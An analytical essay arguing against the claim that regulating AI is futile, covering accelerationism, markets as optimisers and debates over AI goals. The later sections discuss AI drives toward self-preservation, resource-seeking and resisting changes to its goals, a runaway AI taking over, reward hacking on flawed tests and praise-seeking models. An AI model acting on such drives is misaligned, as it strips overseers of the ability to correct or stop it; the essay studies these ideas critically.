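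Barnett and colleagues start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Once the earlier ones exist, several people often make the next one at about the same time. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. Barnett and colleagues add that civilisations with no contact, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, developed many of the same things. They conclude that societies have little choice about what they invent, or in what order.

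Simultaneous invention is strong evidence against relying on one company's restraint, but much weaker evidence against a rule that applies to every company. If Bell had given up on the telephone, Gray would have had one anyway. But both men had to deal with the same patent office, and it gave Bell the patent. The law had a large effect on who could sell telephones, even though it didn't decide whether they would exist.

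Barnett and colleagues know that countries have held some technologies back. They answer that this is easy when there is a good substitute, as coal and gas are for nuclear power, or when the benefits are slow to arrive, as with human cloning. They think that nobody can give up a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, and that AI is one. Even so, they write that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". Their essay, the most famous recent one on the inevitability of AI, therefore stops short of arguing that regulation is futile. They claim that people can't give up AI altogether, but they leave open when it arrives and on what terms.

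Mechanize also differs from Land about what drives the process and who gains from it. Its founders attribute the process to physical constraints and ordinary commercial incentives, which don't require the market to be intelligent. They expect people to live longer and better lives once machines do all the work, whereas Land expects machines to outgrow their human hosts.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, so a society can have an invention without putting it to practical use. He also objects that the theory can't be tested, because its supporters can say that any technology nobody developed can't have offered a decisive advantage. This second objection is only partly fair, because Barnett and colleagues do say beforehand which technologies they mean, and a country that gave one up for a long time would count against their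 claim. But they weaken this test by treating a generation without human cloning as too short a time to tell us much.

Drago's other complaint is that Mechanize is recruiting, and people who believed that their cause was inevitable wouldn't need recruits. But somebody can think that a technology is certain to come and still care whether it comes in ten years or thirty, or who makes money from it. The job advertisement at the end of the essay makes sense as long as its authors think people can change the timing, which is also what a regulator needs. (Drago means the comparison with Calvin as an insult. Land had used it approvingly.)

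Kulveit raises a different problem in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, which is that although humanity isn't a very coordinated agent now, it could become one, and a more coordinated civilisation could choose among technologies. Barnett and colleagues assume that countries will keep acting much as they have so far. That may be a reasonable assumption for the next few years, but no physical constraint makes countries act that way.

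### The same diagnosis with a different conclusion

A person can agree with Land that capitalism is an impersonal, self-reinforcing process and still think politics can change it. Srnicek and Williams, the left accelerationists, argued in their 2013 manifesto that capitalism had started to hold technology back, and that people could take over its infrastructure and put it to other uses. One of their models was Cybersyn, a project under Salvador Allende to coordinate Chile's nationalised factories by telex and computer. Land calls their distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration "wholly artificial", but this conclusion follows mostly from how he defines capital. Cybersyn doesn't settle the dispute, because the 1973 coup ended it after about two years.

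Mark Fisher was a member of the CCRU at Warwick with Land. In *Capitalist Realism* (2009) he described a widespread feeling that no alternative to capitalism is imaginable, and argued that this feeling helps to keep capitalism in place. The argument that regulating AI is futile could likewise be a hyperstition, the CCRU's term for an idea that helps to make itself true. If legislators are convinced that no rule can work, they won't pass any, and the lack of working rules will then look like proof that they were right.

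Noys, who named accelerationism in order to attack it, thinks its supporters are too impressed by capitalism's image of itself as endlessly dynamic. In *Malign Velocities* (2014) he takes up the critic Walter Benjamin's response to Marx, who had called revolutions the locomotives of history. Benjamin wondered whether they were really the passengers reaching for the emergency brake. Three years after Noys's book, Land wrote that what we are living through "appears to be a brake failure". The two disagree about whether anything can slow or stop capitalism, but neither has looked very closely at how it works in practice. To find out whether a particular AI law would work, one has to look at that law and at the companies and countries it is meant to affect.

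### From "cannot" to "should not"

Arguments that a reform can't work are much older than AI. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), a lecture he expanded into *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman identified three objections that people have made again and again to political reforms since the French Revolution. The perversity thesis holds that a reform will bring about the opposite of what its supporters want. The jeopardy thesis holds that it will endanger something valuable that society has already achieved. The futility thesis holds that it will change only the surface, because the "deep" structures of society will stay as they were. Hirschman later described futility in *The American Prospect* as the claim that social engineering is "powerless to alter the natural order of things".

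Hirschman also explained why opponents of a reform are drawn to arguments of this type. If most people like the aim, attacking it is unpopular, so it is easier to praise the aim and regret that the reform won't achieve it. An investor who would hate an AI law even if it worked can say that it is unenforceable, and so avoid having to argue that it should not exist.

People also argue in the opposite direction, from "cannot" to "should not". Barnett and colleagues follow a section headed "Full automation is inevitable" with one headed "Full automation is desirable", and conclude that it would be better to speed up automation than to delay it. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by someone who also believes that technology largely determines what societies are like, points out that they argue for the first claim at length and give the second "a paragraph and a half of possibilities". The second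 claim needs its own evidence, because something can be inevitable and still worth delaying, as death is.

Land's version of the futility thesis is unusual because he says that everything is changing and people can't do anything about it, whereas Hirschman's reactionaries mostly said that nothing really changes. Hirschman noticed something similar on the left. Marx claimed to have found the law by which modern society moves, and Hirschman thought that a belief in necessary stages of history was closely related to the futility thesis, since in both cases people can't alter the outcome. Land took the idea of a society in motion from Marx, but he draws the conservative conclusion that interference is pointless.

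None of this makes the futility argument false, since people with suspicious motives are sometimes right. A critic in the Mises Review complained that someone who accepts a measure's aims has almost no way to oppose it except to say that it won't achieve them. Hirschman's categories can show that an argument is familiar and should be checked with some care, but we still have to check it.

Some policies are futile, and the way to find out which is to measure what they do, as an exchange about "nudges" shows. Nudges are small changes in the way people are offered a choice, such as printing calorie counts on menus. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, accused two critics of nudges of repeating Hirschman's theses, though he accepted that some nudges have little or no effect. Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction, extended*, answered that pointing out a policy's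 failure "is not reactionary when it is true", and cited studies that pool the results of many trials.

Both articles mention another case, which is closer to AI. People often say there is no point in one country cutting its use of fossil fuels, because other countries will burn whatever it leaves. Suppose a country burns 100 tonnes less coal, the world price falls a little, and other countries burn 30 tonnes more. The policy has achieved less than its supporters hoped, but the world still burns 70 tonnes less. It would be futile only if the others burned the whole 100. Anyone who says rivals will undo a rule on frontier AI needs a similar estimate of how much of its effect they would undo.

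## Whether a market is an optimiser, and whether it is intelligent

The futility argument begins with the premise that capitalism is a runaway optimiser of the same kind that a runaway AI would be. The term "optimiser" is broad enough to include natural selection and may well include markets, but a market would have to meet a much stricter standard to be the same kind of thing as an AI.

### Tin and the price system

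The best case for the premise comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who was writing about central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he asked how a society can use knowledge scattered among millions of people, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship has room in its hold. No planning board could collect it all.

His example is tin. Suppose three firms each want a tonne. A tonne is worth £40,000 to a maker of solder, £30,000 to a cannery and £20,000 to a maker of toy soldiers. When three tonnes are for sale, all three firms can buy at any price up to £20,000. If a mine floods and only two tonnes are left, the firms bid the price above £20,000, and the toymaker switches to another metal. The tin goes to the uses worth most in money, though nobody ranked the uses or told the toymaker to stop buying.

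Hayek thought it "very significant" that the firms needn't know whether the price rose because of the mine or because somebody had invented a new use for tin. The adjustment then spreads to substitutes for tin, and to substitutes for those. He wrote that a single mind with all the information might have reached the same result, and that calling the price system a kind of telecommunications is "more than a metaphor".

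Land can fairly claim this as support, because a market does solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. But Hayek also wrote that people use resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". Those ends belong to the cannery and the toymaker rather than to the market. A telephone network also carries messages that no single operator understands, but that doesn't mean it has goals of its own.

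Ludwig von Mises, an older economist of the same school, was stricter. As Lê told Land, Mises rejected the idea that the market is an autonomous machine, because he thought everything a market does comes down to people's conscious decisions. Lê sides with Hayek on this, but Hayek's market has no purposes of its own either.

### Firms as trial and error

Competition among firms looks more like a search. Suppose a hundred bakeries each make a random change to their methods every year, and half of the changes raise costs. If the ten bakeries with the highest costs close and new owners copy the ten with the lowest, the average cost of making bread will tend to fall, even if no baker understands why. Training a neural network is a similar but far more efficient search, because the training program calculates which way to adjust each parameter instead of trying changes at random.

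Markets and AI training also share a weakness, because the score in each can fail to measure what people wanted it to measure. A model can get high marks by exploiting a flaw in the test, and a company can make money without making anything better. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk from December 2017, the science fiction writer Charles Stross gives the example of car makers, who paid lobbyists to get laws that favoured cars over buses and trams. He describes this as companies manipulating their environment so that money flows to them regardless.

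So a market does optimise some things, such as ovens and fishing nets, at least roughly. But Land needs the whole economy to be an optimiser, and selection among its parts doesn't guarantee that. For example, trees compete for light, and a taller tree shades its neighbours, so natural selection favours height and trees put a lot of wood into their trunks. Yet the forest as a whole catches about as much light as it would if every tree were a metre tall.

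### What a whole market maximises

Economists do have a famous result about what a whole market achieves, the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. It has several conditions:

- Every good that anyone cares about has a market and a price.
- No buyer or seller is big enough to influence prices.
- Everyone knows the quality of what they are buying.
- Nobody's production or consumption affects anyone else except through prices, so there is no pollution, for example.
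- People would always prefer a little more of something.

If these conditions hold, and supply equals demand for every good, the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no possible rearrangement would make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

To prove this, suppose a rearrangement made Ann better off and nobody worse off. At the market prices, Ann's new basket of goods must cost more than she could afford, or she would already have bought it. Nobody else's new basket can cost less than their old one, or they could have afforded something better. So the new baskets cost more in total than the old ones. But the firms were already producing the most valuable output they could at those prices, so the economy can't supply the new baskets.

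Real markets break these conditions all the time. One common reason is that many products have a large fixed cost. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, gives the example of a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which uses up a crew and a runway slot however few passengers it carries. When fixed costs are high, producers' average costs fall as they grow, so a few of them can end up with enough power to set prices. Frontier AI fits this description well, since a model is very expensive to train and cheap to copy.

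Even where the theorem applies, Pareto efficiency isn't something a market could maximise. Suppose two hungry people have ten loaves between them. Giving all ten to one of them is Pareto efficient, and so is giving them five each, because in both cases any change would leave somebody with less bread. The Pareto test doesn't rank these two outcomes. It also doesn't rank giving one person all ten loaves above giving each of them four and throwing two away, since the second person prefers four loaves to none. Which of the many efficient outcomes a market reaches depends on who owned what to begin with.

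A technical reply comes from the economist Takashi Negishi, who showed in 1960 that, under standard assumptions, a competitive equilibrium does maximise a weighted sum of everyone's wellbeing. But the weights depend on people's wealth, so a rich person's wellbeing generally counts for more, and the weights change whenever wealth changes hands. A tax that moves money from the solder maker to the toymaker, for example, changes which sum the market maximises. Since a government can change this goal through taxation, it is a strange one to attribute to a runaway machine.

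Wealth also affects who gets tin in a market. Suppose a charity needs a tonne to can food for a famine and can raise only £15,000. The toymaker gets tin before the charity does. Shalizi objects to this, but thinks the problem comes from combining markets with gross inequality rather than from trade itself.

Nor can an economy sensibly aim to maximise profit, though a single firm can, at least roughly. Shalizi points out that profits are money, and money is a claim on things other people produce, so the economy would be trying to "maximize its claims on itself". Land would probably answer that he means growth in productive capacity, not money. Competition does favour firms that grow, but this gives the economy a tendency rather than a target, much as the trees tend to get taller. Land himself complains that people spend capitalism's proceeds on other projects, so if the economy were maximising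 its own growth, it would be doing so rather badly.

### How hard the calculation is

A market might still be superhuman at finding prices that balance supply and demand. Under suitable conditions such prices exist, but they may be extremely hard to find.

Suppose every room in a building has either one door or two, and you start in a room with one. If you always leave by the door you didn't come in by, you must eventually reach another one-door room, because the building is finite and you can never walk in a circle. The second one-door room therefore certainly exists, but finding it this way might take very long. If the room numbers have 100 binary digits, there could be about 10³⁰ rooms, and the walk might take 40 trillion years even at a billion rooms a second.

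Many problems in economics have this structure. One is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. Every finite game has at least one if players may randomise. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009), by Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, proves that finding one in a game with several players is, in general, as hard as any problem of the one-door kind. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved in 2006 that this holds even with two players. Their result also applies to markets in which people want goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, because other researchers had shown how to translate a two-player game into such a market.

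Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of these problems quickly. If they are right, some markets have equilibrium prices that nobody could calculate in a human lifetime. Traders couldn't reliably find those prices by haggling either, since haggling is also a way of computing them. But these results are about the worst case, and prices in real economies may be easier to find. Fast methods exist for some kinds of market, including those in which all goods are substitutes for one another.

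Shalizi estimated how long a computer would take to plan an economy. With the best methods he knew of in 2012, the time grew roughly as *n*³·⁵, where *n* is the number of different goods. The Soviet Union had about 12 million products in 1983, and he generously assumed that a computer could plan for that many in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the planner has to treat each product in each place as a separate good. With a thousand places, the calculation takes 1,000³·⁵ times as long, which is about 30 billion seconds, or a thousand years.

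Researchers have found faster methods since then, so the thousand-year estimate is out of date, but his next point doesn't depend on it. Some Soviet reformers hoped that planners could calculate only the right prices and let factories trade. As far as anyone knew, calculating those prices was as hard as calculating the whole plan.

Real economies avoid the difficulty by accepting less than the optimal plan. If a programmer split the planning problem into thousands of small ones and had a separate computer solve each, mostly ignoring the others, each computer would be doing roughly what a firm does. Prices would let the computers take some account of one another. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell showing that people who trade in pairs can get close to an equilibrium in a time that grows only as *n*². A thousandfold increase in goods then multiplies the time by a million, rather than by 30 billion.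 But the result depends on who trades with whom, and in what order.

A market can still be an optimiser despite these results. Training a neural network is also intractable in the worst case, and developers accept parameters that work well without proof that they are the best. But the results count against the idea that the market is already a superintelligence whose solutions no government could improve on, because a market whose outcome depends on the order of trading may well miss better ones.

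The results don't show that planning is impossible, either. In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi wrote that planning works when planners have good data, a clear objective and a small enough problem. Firms plan this way every day. Shalizi also quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a Martian looking at Earth through a telescope that showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines. The Martian would see mostly green, because most workers are inside organisations, taking instructions. Much of what people credit to the market's intelligence happens inside firms, where managers direct the work.

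### What would make something an intelligent agent

Whether a market is intelligent depends partly on what "intelligent" means. By the tests used here, an intelligent agent has a goal and tries other means of reaching it when one fails. It has an internal model of the world, which can be wrong. It plans by comparing what different actions would lead to before taking one, and it corrects its errors.

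| | Goal | Model of the world | Planning | Correction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A temperature somebody else chose | One reading | No | Yes, of the temperature only |
| Natural selection | No | No | No | Yes, over generations |
| Ant colony | Yes, such as gathering food | A little, in its scent trails | Hardly any | Yes, though it can get stuck |
| Firm | Yes | Yes, in accounts and forecasts | Yes | Yes, often late |
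| Whole market | None beyond its members' | Partly, in prices | Only by its members | Yes, for things that have prices |
| Current AI agent | Yes, from its instructions and training | Yes | Yes | Yes, often within seconds |

The ant colony is the hardest case, and the nearest to a market. Ants lay scent on the way back from food, and other ants follow it. Ants on the shorter of two paths get back sooner, so that path gets more scent and attracts more ants. The colony finds the quicker route although no ant has compared the two. But in experiments in the 1980s, some colonies that had settled on a long path stayed on it after a shorter one opened up, because the same positive feedback kept reinforcing the scent on the long path.

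Firms do much better on these tests than markets. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain why in *Group Agency* (2011), which argues that some organisations are agents in their own right. Suppose a company's three directors agree to release a new AI model only if it is both safe and profitable. One director thinks it is both, another thinks it is safe but unprofitable, and the third thinks it is profitable but unsafe. Two directors therefore think it is safe and two think it is profitable, but two oppose releasing it. If the board adopted each majority view, it would contradict itself.

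A board that wants to act consistently therefore needs a procedure. It might vote on each reason and accept whatever conclusion follows. It would then release the model even though two of the three directors oppose the release. For List and Pettit, this is how a group can come to have views that aren't just the views of most of its members.

A market has something a little like this procedure. If the same tin sells for different prices in London and Rotterdam, traders will buy it in one city and sell it in the other until the gap closes. That makes prices more consistent, but nobody uses those prices to decide what the market as a whole should do. Traders who expect a poor harvest may store grain. The country then has food in the spring, as if it had planned ahead, because individual traders planned for their own profit.

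No single neuron plans anything either, as someone sympathetic to Land could object. But a person's neurons together produce a single choice, such as whether to take the train or drive, and the person then acts on it. It is hard to find a comparable moment at which a market considers two futures for itself and picks one. Such a moment would be good evidence for Land's view.

### Others who make the comparison

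Like Land, several writers see a likeness between companies and AI, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion about regulation. Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He compares them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns everything it can reach into them. A car company aims to make cars, but more fundamentally it has to bring in revenue, or it will go bankrupt or a bigger company will buy it.

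Stross then says that regulatory agencies are the tool we use to stop such maximisers from running amok. Cars in the 1950s didn't come with seat belts as standard, and today's cars are much safer because governments insisted. He is gloomy about how often regulators fail and admits he has no answer for new technologies. He also notes that real companies, unlike the paperclip maximiser, have several aims at once, including whatever the current boss wants. But he is comparing the maximiser with the firm, not with capitalism as a whole, and governments register, inspect and sometimes break up firms.

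Another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, made a similar comparison the same month in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He discusses Elon Musk's story of a strawberry-picking AI that does terrible things to pick more strawberries. Chiang thinks technology executives imagine AI this way because their own companies behave like this, and that they have created "a devil in their own image". In a passage from the essay that a reader posted in MetaFilter's *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), he calls it ironic to talk about making AI friendly when society did nothing to align Facebook or Amazon with the public good. Chiang suspects that friendly AI is more fun to think about than regulating an industry.

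The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted that companies and future AIs are both "non-human optimizers", but objected to using the likeness as evidence that AI isn't dangerous. Stars resemble fusion power plants, he wrote, but this doesn't show that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant. Some of his readers answered that Chiang was mainly writing about capitalism, which seems a fair reading. Still, Alexander's objection works just as well against Land's followers, because a resemblance to markets can't show that AI is uncontrollable.

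*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) also compares AI models to markets, as well as to bureaucracies and print, but concludes that the models aren't agents at all. A price compresses a vast amount of detail about production into one number, and a language model compresses a vast amount of human writing into something people can query. Earlier technologies of this sort did a lot of damage, and people eventually built institutions to limit it, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. These institutions worked unevenly, needed constant revision, and came about only because people campaigned for them.

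Farrell and Shalizi, two of the four authors, have since discussed Land by name in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they count his idea of a "feral, self-aware, and all-devouring" economic system among the myths of the 1990s. Like Lê, they say the Singularity has already happened, and they date its start to the Industrial Revolution two centuries ago. But they deny that markets or bureaucracies have anything that could reasonably count as intentions. In his 2012 essay, Shalizi agreed with Marx that each of us faces the market as "an autonomous and deeply alien force". He added that a democracy can feel just as alien, and that we can use each of these powers to check the others.

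Their account is weaker on AI than on markets. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that AI systems were very far from matching people's ability to act in a changing world and revise their beliefs about it, a claim that has dated quickly. Farrell and Shalizi still say that language models are not optimisers, although optimisers adjust their parameters during training. That distinction is useful and may be right about a model that only predicts the next word, but developers now build agents out of these models. An agent can break a software task into steps, write the code, run it, read the error message and try something else. It therefore passes the tests for planning and correcting errors, whatever the underlying network is doing. The comparison with print and banking can still hold, since firms are agents too and we regulate them.

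In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an essay of August 2026, Schneier and Sanders make a more practical distinction, between AI and the market incentives that shape its use. They imagine an AI assistant that makes a doctor five times as productive. The practice could give its doctors more time with each patient, or give one doctor all the patients and dismiss the other four. They think market incentives will decide which, and that a society can change those incentives separately from the technology. They also point to Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built on public computers without trying to make a profit. Apertus is a small example compared with the commercial models, but it counts against the claim that AI and capital are the same thing.

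Schneier and Sanders say that China's success with open-weight models shows that any pledge to scale back deployment is futile. But they want taxes on AI profits, strong antitrust enforcement and rules that make companies pay for the energy they use, so they must think laws can change where the process goes.

### What carries over from markets to AI

| | A market | Frontier AI | Does it carry over? |
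|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nobody runs the whole | Nobody runs the whole industry, though each company has managers | Yes |
| Selection | Favours firms that grow | Favours models and companies that win users and investment | Yes |
| Speed | Firms learn over months and years | Training and agents get feedback in seconds or less | No |
| Copying | Rivals imitate a good firm slowly and imperfectly | A copy of a model is exact | No |
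| Objective | Each firm has its own, and the whole has none | Developers specify a score for each stage of training | No |
| Responsibility | No one answers for the whole | Each model has a developer | No |

The main lesson for AI is that good intentions may not be enough. A manager who wants to be cautious may lose customers to one who doesn't, whether they run AI companies or bakeries. Like simultaneous invention, this is a stronger argument against relying on one company's restraint than against a rule for every company. How far competition would defeat such a rule depends on who is competing and where, which the similarity between markets and AI doesn't settle.

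AI is harder to govern than a market because it can be adjusted and copied much faster. A company that had published accounts every quarter since 1844, when Parliament made companies easy to register, would by now have had about 730 rounds of feedback. A large training run can adjust a model's parameters several hundred thousand times in a few months. A successful bakery has to find premises and train staff before it can open a second shop, whereas a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in under 15 minutes.

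The other two differences help regulators. Developers choose what to reward at each stage of training, so a regulator can ask what they chose and tell them to change it, although a model may not end up pursuing exactly what its developers rewarded. Developers can also be identified and located, so a court can order one to withhold a model, whereas nobody could receive an order for the market to stop growing. If the developer has already published the model's parameters, though, the court would also have to find everyone who had downloaded them.

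## Whether competition overrides any goal an AI is given

A law that makes developers train their models to refuse certain requests will do little good if the models later drop the aims their developers gave them, as Land thinks they will. His reasons come from a dispute with AI safety researchers about whether intelligence brings goals of its own.

### Orthogonality and the basic AI drives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard version of the researchers' view in *Superintelligence* (2014). His orthogonality thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence could "in principle" have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. He pictures intelligence and goals as the orthogonal (perpendicular) axes of a graph, with a possible mind at more or less every point.

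Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* supports this with a story about an alien who offers people a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, even though the goal is silly. An AI could reason the same way and act on it without being paid.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), that very different goals call for many of the same subgoals. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants to cure malaria will both do better if they stay switched on and have more money and better software. So an AI might seek power even if nobody asked it to. Omohundro also argued that an AI would tend to protect its own goals. An AI that wants paperclips can see that it would make fewer if it stopped wanting them, so it has a reason to resist the change.

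People use the word "orthogonality" for claims of very different strength. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers on AI for defending a modest claim about which minds are possible, then relying on a much stronger one, that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motives. Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), finds the same ambiguity in Bostrom's words "in principle". Every kind of mind might be possible even if some are far more likely to exist than others.

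For the futility argument, it helps to keep three claims apart.

| Claim | What it means | Does Land need it to be false? |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal | No |
| Training | Developers can give an AI the goal they intend | No |
| Selection | When many AIs compete, the goals people gave them survive | Yes |

Land can accept that an AI with a foolish goal is possible, because it could still lose to its competitors. Bad training wouldn't be enough to support his claim, because an AI that learned the wrong goal might have learned almost anything, such as a craving for praise. Even if training worked perfectly, competition could still weed out the AIs that had learned what their developers wanted.

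### Land's argument, step by step

In his blog post "Against Orthogonality", Land accepts the basic AI drives and claims that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes". The blogger Malcolm Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes the passage at length. Land lists the drives as self-preservation, efficiency, gaining resources and creativity, which leaves out the protection of one's goals. Elsewhere on the blog he treats the improvement of intelligence as the drive that matters most. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

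1. Almost any goal requires an AI to pursue the basic drives, and above all to become more intelligent.
2. An AI that cares only about improving itself will improve faster than one that also serves an outside goal.
3. When AIs compete, those that improve faster displace the rest.
4. So AIs that serve outside goals eventually disappear.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026) makes a more careful version of the argument. It concedes that pure reason can't force a goal on any mind, and claims only that goals pursued by becoming more intelligent have "a systematic Darwinian advantage". It argues that if selection eventually settles on a final goal, that goal will be the improvement of intelligence itself, rather than human morality or making paperclips.

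The argument's weak step is the claim that serving an outside goal slows an AI down. Suppose three AIs start with 1,000 computers each and can expand by 10% a year. The first, a self-improver, reinvests everything because growth is its only goal. The second, a spender, uses up 1% of its computers each year making paperclips. The third, a saver, also has the goal of making paperclips, but it plans to make none for a hundred years so that it can make more later.

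After a century the self-improver has about 13.8 million computers and the spender about 5 million. The spender's share is shrinking, as Land would predict, but the spender itself has grown to 5,000 times its original size and will disappear only if its rivals attack it or resources run out. The saver also has 13.8 million computers, because it has done exactly what the self-improver did for the whole century, so competition couldn't favour either of them. An AI can value intelligence purely as a means and still pursue it as hard as any other AI.

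Land's side answers that the saver must keep an unused goal through a century of redesigning itself. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a while, but eventually a puff of wind will tip it over, and it won't stand up again by itself.

This is a real difficulty, but engineers can stabilise things that would otherwise fall over. A motor can balance a pole indefinitely if a sensor measures the tilt and the motor keeps moving the base to correct it, which is negative feedback again. Suppose each redesign of an AI carries a 1% risk of altering its goal. After a hundred redesigns, the chance that the goal is intact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the AI compares each new version with the old one and catches 99 of every 100 alterations, the chance rises to about 99%. An AI that is trying to achieve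 its goal has good reason to make these checks, but they will work only if it can recognise an altered goal, and nobody knows how well a future AI could do that.

Land also argues from biology that every final value in nature came about through the "hypertrophy of an instrumental value", meaning that whatever animals want for its own sake began as a means to survival. Pollack finds this plausible. But a value that began as a means to survival need not still be one. Parents' love for their children presumably evolved because it helped to spread genes, yet people who adopt a child love the child too. So on Land's own account, evolution has produced creatures with final goals that aren't basic drives.

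In another post, "Stupid Monsters", Land argues that natural selection never made human minds serve their genes, so enslaving a mind to an outside purpose must be "a tough-to-impossible problem". People who use contraception support that argument, but they are also evidence against the claim that competition overrides other goals, because they pursue aims that natural selection doesn't reward and their species still dominates the planet. Land could reply that selection may yet eliminate those aims, but then he has to say how long that would take.

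Evolution may be a poor guide to AI training. The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that the animals of one generation together go through many billions of learning steps and lose the results when they die. Differences in reproduction then slightly change the balance of traits in the next generation. Pope was writing about sudden jumps in ability, but the contrast also matters for goals, because a developer adjusts the trained network directly and keeps the result, while evolution can only adjust the genes that build a brain.

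### Gandhi and the pill

AI safety researchers use a thought experiment to explain why an AI would protect its goals. Somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die, and he can see that he would kill people if he took it.

In "Will-to-Think", Land substitutes a different pill, which would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values, perhaps radically, in ways nobody can predict. Gandhi can't study the changes beforehand, because he would need the pill to understand them. Land thinks Gandhi can only take the pill or refuse it, and that the choice depends on whether we trust anything more than intelligence to tell us what is right. He considers any answer other than no self-contradictory. He also says we can't agree to think about the matter without having already decided it.

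That last move is clever, but thinking about a question for an afternoon doesn't commit anyone to thinking without limit, whatever it does to them. Gandhi also has more than two options. He could ask for a smaller dose, or look for other ways of becoming more intelligent and pick the one least likely to change his values. He could also first spend some years working out what would make a change of values an improvement rather than a corruption.

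Land's likely answer is that a Gandhi who waits will lose. He writes that when some people choose to think and others don't, the question is "Who's going to win?" Suppose the pill works overnight and the safer method takes ten years. A rival who swallows the pill today gets a ten-year lead, which could easily be decisive. But if nobody else has a pill, caution only delays Gandhi by ten years. So all the pressure on him comes from the rival, not from intelligence as such. The section "Whether rivals will undo any restraint" covers whether AI developers are in that position and whether a rule could get them out of it.

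If nobody can foresee how the pill would change Gandhi's values, Land can't foresee that Gandhi would end up valuing intelligence above everything else. The pill might instead make Gandhi a more determined pacifist.

### Neither orthogonal nor diagonal

Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, disagrees with both Bostrom and Land. In Bostrom's view, goals are orthogonal to intelligence, meaning the two are independent. In Land's diagonal view, all minds move towards the same goal as they become more intelligent. Taylor proposes a view in between, which she calls oblique, in which becoming more intelligent changes what an agent wants but doesn't lead all agents to the same goal.

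Part of her case is about consistency. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny to swap coffee for tea, another to swap the tea for juice and a third to swap the juice for coffee. They end up with the drink they started with and have lost three pence. A cleverer person would notice this and make their preferences consistent. Some sets of goals therefore don't survive an increase in intelligence, although a huge number of consistent ones remain.

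The other part is about concepts. An agent's goals refer to the world as the agent understands it, and learning can change that understanding. Something similar happened in property law. An old maxim held that whoever owned land also owned the air above it, up to the heavens. Once there were aeroplanes, this would have made every flight across the country a series of trespasses. In 1946 the US Supreme Court said that the maxim had no place in the modern world, but it kept enough of the old idea of ownership to rule for a chicken farmer whose land military planes were crossing at very low altitude.

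If Taylor is right, nobody can write down an AI's goals once and expect them to mean the same thing after the AI has become far more intelligent. Developers would then have reason to keep checking an AI's goals after release. But this wouldn't establish Land's claim that competition overrides any goal an AI is given, since goals that shift as an AI learns may still depend on the original ones.

### Winning and being right

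The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani is much harsher in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025). His main charge is that Land treats winning as a justification. Even if self-improving intelligences do outcompete all others, he argues, it doesn't follow that they are better or that anyone should be on their side.

He applies this to the conclusion of "Will-to-Think", where Land calls a superintelligence Pythia, after the priestess of the oracle at Delphi. Land reasons that whatever we consistently want "leads through Pythia", so Pythia is what we really want. Negarestani answers that this confuses what we need to reach a goal with the goal itself. He needs oxygen in order to write, for example, but his goal is to write.

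This seems right as a reply to anyone who admires the future Land describes. It is weaker against the argument that regulation is futile, because a runaway AI could take over without having any right to, and regulators would still have to stop it.

Another of Negarestani's objections does bear on whether selection destroys goals. Following the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, he distinguishes a trait found among survivors from a trait that helped them survive. A heart makes a thumping noise, but animals with hearts survived because the heart pumps blood, and the noise is a by-product. Similarly, the saver's wish for paperclips accompanies a century of rapid growth. To show that competition removes such goals, Land would have to show that they are a competitive disadvantage, which he mostly assumes.

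### Whether training produces the goals that developers intend

Even with no competitors, an AI might learn the wrong goals, because training rewards what a model does, and very different goals can lead to the same behaviour.

Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever users approve of its answers. A model whose goal is to help people and one whose only goal is to win praise will both usually score well. The developer can't tell them apart by their scores until the two goals conflict, for example when a user is proud of a business plan that is bound to fail.

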